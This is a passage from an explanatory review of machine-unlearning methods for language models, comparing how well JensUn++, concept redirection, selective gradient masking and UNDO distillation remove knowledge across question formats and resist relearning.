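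Most of the damage from NPO and RMU would not have shown up in a test of general knowledge, or in a test that reuses retain questions from training, as the earlier dataset does. NPO raised accuracy on those retain questions from 27.7% to 76.5% because the model had memorised them, but accuracy on new questions about the same subjects fell from 36.0% to 20.8%.

The full SUITE data includes retain questions of all these kinds, and they restored much of what JensUn++ had lost. The model answered 36% of the questions about the shuttle's other history, compared with 44% before unlearning. It scored 62% on questions that merely share a word, slightly lower than after direct-only training. Leaving questions with the same sentence form out of the retain set made more difference than leaving out any other type the researchers tested.

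### Refusing in the middle of an answer

Training a model to refuse worked badly in Ye and colleagues' tests, where the refusals hardly carried over to multiple choice. JensUn++ also trains refusals, but in half of its training examples the model first sees part of the correct answer and must then switch to refusing. In the other half, the refusal comes straight after the question. On retain questions, a second loss keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's.

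When the examples that begin with part of the answer were left out of training, 48% of the Challenger facts could still be recovered, compared with none for the complete method. The training loss was almost zero in both cases. The model trained without those examples had learned to refuse the questions in the forget set perfectly, but it could still answer other versions of them.

When the researchers used JensUn++ to remove all four topics in turn from the Llama model, the share of facts that could still be retrieved fell from 95% to 3%. Retained knowledge fell from 53.2% to 51.6%, and knowledge of other facts about the same subjects fell from 44.0% to 38.7%. Questions in French or Spanish and requests to play a role revealed no further facts. This is encouraging because unlearning in one language often leaves answers available in others, but SUITE includes no multiple-choice questions or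 programming tasks.

Some of this removal is suppression, as expected from a method that teaches refusals. When the researchers removed all four topics together, 0% to 10% of the facts remained accessible, depending on the model. Retraining on the harmless retain questions raised this to 11% to 23%, and other methods recovered more.

Developers who use this approach have to write a lot of material. Each topic in SUITE needs more than 400 retain questions to protect the knowledge around 25 facts. Writing enough questions is manageable for one historical event but much harder for a whole field of biology.

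### Varying the sentence structure

A forget set can also be too uniform within a single format. Yoon and colleagues, who found that retraining on similarly worded questions brought back forgotten names, traced this to what unlearning had suppressed. In TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, a typical answer begins "The full name of the author born in" and ends with the name. The researchers compared the model's loss on the standard phrasing with its loss on the name:

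loss ratio = average loss on the phrasing / average loss on the name

The ratio kept rising during unlearning, so the model was losing the phrasing faster than the name. Retraining on questions about other authors' names restored both the phrasing and the forgotten names. A model that had never trained on the forgotten authors produced none of their names after the same retraining, which confirms that the names came from the unlearned model's weights.

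An earlier benchmark, BLUR, concluded that the topic of the retraining text mattered most. Yoon and colleagues found that its larger sets of on-topic text had also given the models more training steps. When they gave every text the same number of steps and compared the best results, most of the on-topic text's advantage disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless filler text worked about as well as passages about Harry.

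Their remedy is to paraphrase the forget set before unlearning. They measured how alike two sentences are by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sentence

GPT-4o rewrote the questions about names in varied structures, which lowered their average similarity to the retraining questions from 0.45 to 0.22. The loss ratio then settled near 1, meaning unlearning suppressed the names as much as the phrasing. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrased questions, retraining recovered no names.

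Paraphrasing also did less damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep, because the model needed fewer steps to forget. On questions about authors it was meant to remember, overlap with the right answers was 0.41 after unlearning with paraphrases, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original wording. That is still a heavy loss, since the model answered nearly all such questions correctly before unlearning. The study varied sentence structure within ordinary questions and did not test whether the benefit extends to multiple choice or other formats.

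### Redirecting a concept

Writing more questions will never cover every format. Ye and colleagues argue that developers should instead target the model's internal representation of a person, which all questions about that person have in common. Their method, rank-one concept redirection, changes the weights so that the model continues text containing "Stephen King" as if the name were "Donald Trump".

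The method works at the last token of the name, where the model combines the name's parts. It changes one matrix of weights in an early layer, in three steps:

1. Run five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model and average the activations that enter the matrix at the end of the name. Call this average k, and call the matrix's output for it v.
2. Record the layer's overall activation at the end of each name, h(King) and h(Trump). The difference R = h(Trump) − h(King) is the change the new output should make.
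3. Add an update Δ to the matrix so that it turns k into v + R and leaves its output for other inputs alone.

The update is

Δ = R kᵀP (k kᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. P is a projection that removes every direction the model commonly uses, which the researchers estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. The formula simplifies to

Δ = R (Pk)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀPk)

If an input x lies entirely in common directions, Px is zero, so the update doesn't affect it. For King's name, the output moves by s / (1 + s) of R, where s = kᵀPk. If s were 9, the output would move 90% of the way towards Trump. The redirection works better the more King's activation differs from common ones.

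The table shows how far the probability of the right answer fell in Ye and colleagues' four formats. The figures in brackets show the change for people whose information the model should have kept.

| Model | Question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled-out answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 71.5% (3.5%) | 59.6% (7.8%) | 24.5% (3.1%) | 28.7% (1.8%) |
| Mistral 7B | 59.0% (7.2%) | 44.9% (6.4%) | 18.7% (1.9%) | 22.2% (rose by 3.3%) |

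In Llama 3, redirection removed more knowledge than gradient ascent in every format and did less harm to facts about other people. But it didn't narrow the gap between fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions, which test the same facts. With both methods, the fall on multiple choice was 41% as large as the fall on blanks, or about 63% after correcting for guessing. Redirection helped more in Mistral, where gradient ascent had lowered multiple-choice scores by only 3%.

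So the method is more selective without being independent of format, as its designers intended. It may still depend on format partly because a multiple-choice question shows the right answer, which could lead the model back to King through details other than the name.

Redirection should also be weak against questions that leave out the name, because it acts only when the model processes the name. For example, someone could ask who wrote *Carrie* without mentioning King. None of the four formats was designed to test this, but SUITE's reversed and indirect questions would.

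Redirecting one person this way took 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO, though the developer must first compute P once for each model. The main drawback is that the method replaces everything about the person, so a developer could not use it to remove Steve Jobs's medical history and keep the facts about his career. It also produces false statements. When asked where King's family settled when he was 11, the redirected model answered Queens, New York, which fits Trump.

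Redirecting to random noise keeps the model from attributing details of someone else's life to King, but it removed slightly less knowledge. Another version, which led the model to refuse, did better than the original on some formats, but its results varied more across formats.

### Confining a topic to removable weights

Instead of searching for knowledge after training, a developer can decide in advance where the model will store it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a way to do this called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of every layer for an unwanted topic and treat the training text in three ways:

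- When a text is labelled as unwanted, training updates only the reserved weights.
- When a text is labelled as wanted, the model processes it with the reserved weights set to zero, so that it learns to manage without them.
- When a text has no label, training proceeds normally and can update all the weights.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. A copy saved before this step still has the knowledge and could be given to trusted users such as biosecurity researchers.

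Masking handles unlabelled unwanted text better than data filtering does. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as usual. With masking, the model already relies on the reserved weights for that topic, so unlabelled text on the topic mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues call this absorption, and confirmed it by measuring the updates that different texts would cause with the masking switched off.

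They also measured how much unwanted knowledge leaks into the rest of the model. In one experiment, they trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. This means less than 1% of what it could have learned from the unlabelled text had leaked. Leakage fell as they increased the model from 8 million to 64 million weights.

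A second experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer was enough to do this. The resulting model was worse at predicting biology articles than two models trained on filtered data. One filter dropped biology articles, and a stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The model with biology removed kept more knowledge of those related fields than the model trained with the stricter filter.

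The method made the model slightly worse at predicting general text, equivalent to losing 5–6% of the training computation. The removal withstood fine-tuning about as well as strict filtering did. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU.

Absorption could help removal hold across formats. If a classifier trained on papers misses a forum post about the same topic, masking might still send what the model learns from that post to the reserved weights. But Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text. The models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so they did not compare question formats.

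Absorption across formats depends on the model processing a forum post and a paper on the same subject in similar ways. Researchers could test this by labelling only the papers, leaving textbooks and exam questions on the topic unlabelled, then deleting the reserved weights and asking questions in each format.

### Training a new model to imitate an unlearned one

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses this to make unlearning last. It starts from a failed experiment in which a model with the unwanted knowledge learned to imitate one that had never seen it. Even with this ideal teacher, a few steps of fine-tuning could bring the knowledge back, because the model had learned to give the right outputs while its weights still held the unwanted knowledge.

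A student that starts from random weights has nothing to hide. When it imitates an unlearned model, it picks up the teacher's useful abilities and leaves the suppressed ones behind. Training such a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers developed a cheaper procedure called UNDO:

1. Unlearn the unwanted knowledge with an existing method.
2. Copy the unlearned model and add random noise to the copy's weights, which partly destroys what they store.
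3. Train the noisy copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs.

Adding more noise makes the removal harder to reverse, but repairing the copy then takes more training. At its strongest setting, UNDO withstood fine-tuning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% as much computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. These results are from language and arithmetic tasks, but UNDO also made removal more durable on WMDP.

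Removal that withstands fine-tuning may still miss some formats, because the student learns from whatever knowledge remains in the teacher's outputs. Suppose the teacher no longer answers direct questions about a virus but still picks the right option in multiple choice. If the distillation text includes such multiple-choice questions, the student can learn the answers from the teacher's choices. If the text contains nothing about the virus, the student has little chance to relearn the fact in any format and would keep only knowledge that survived the noise. Scoring both models in each format would show which of these happens.
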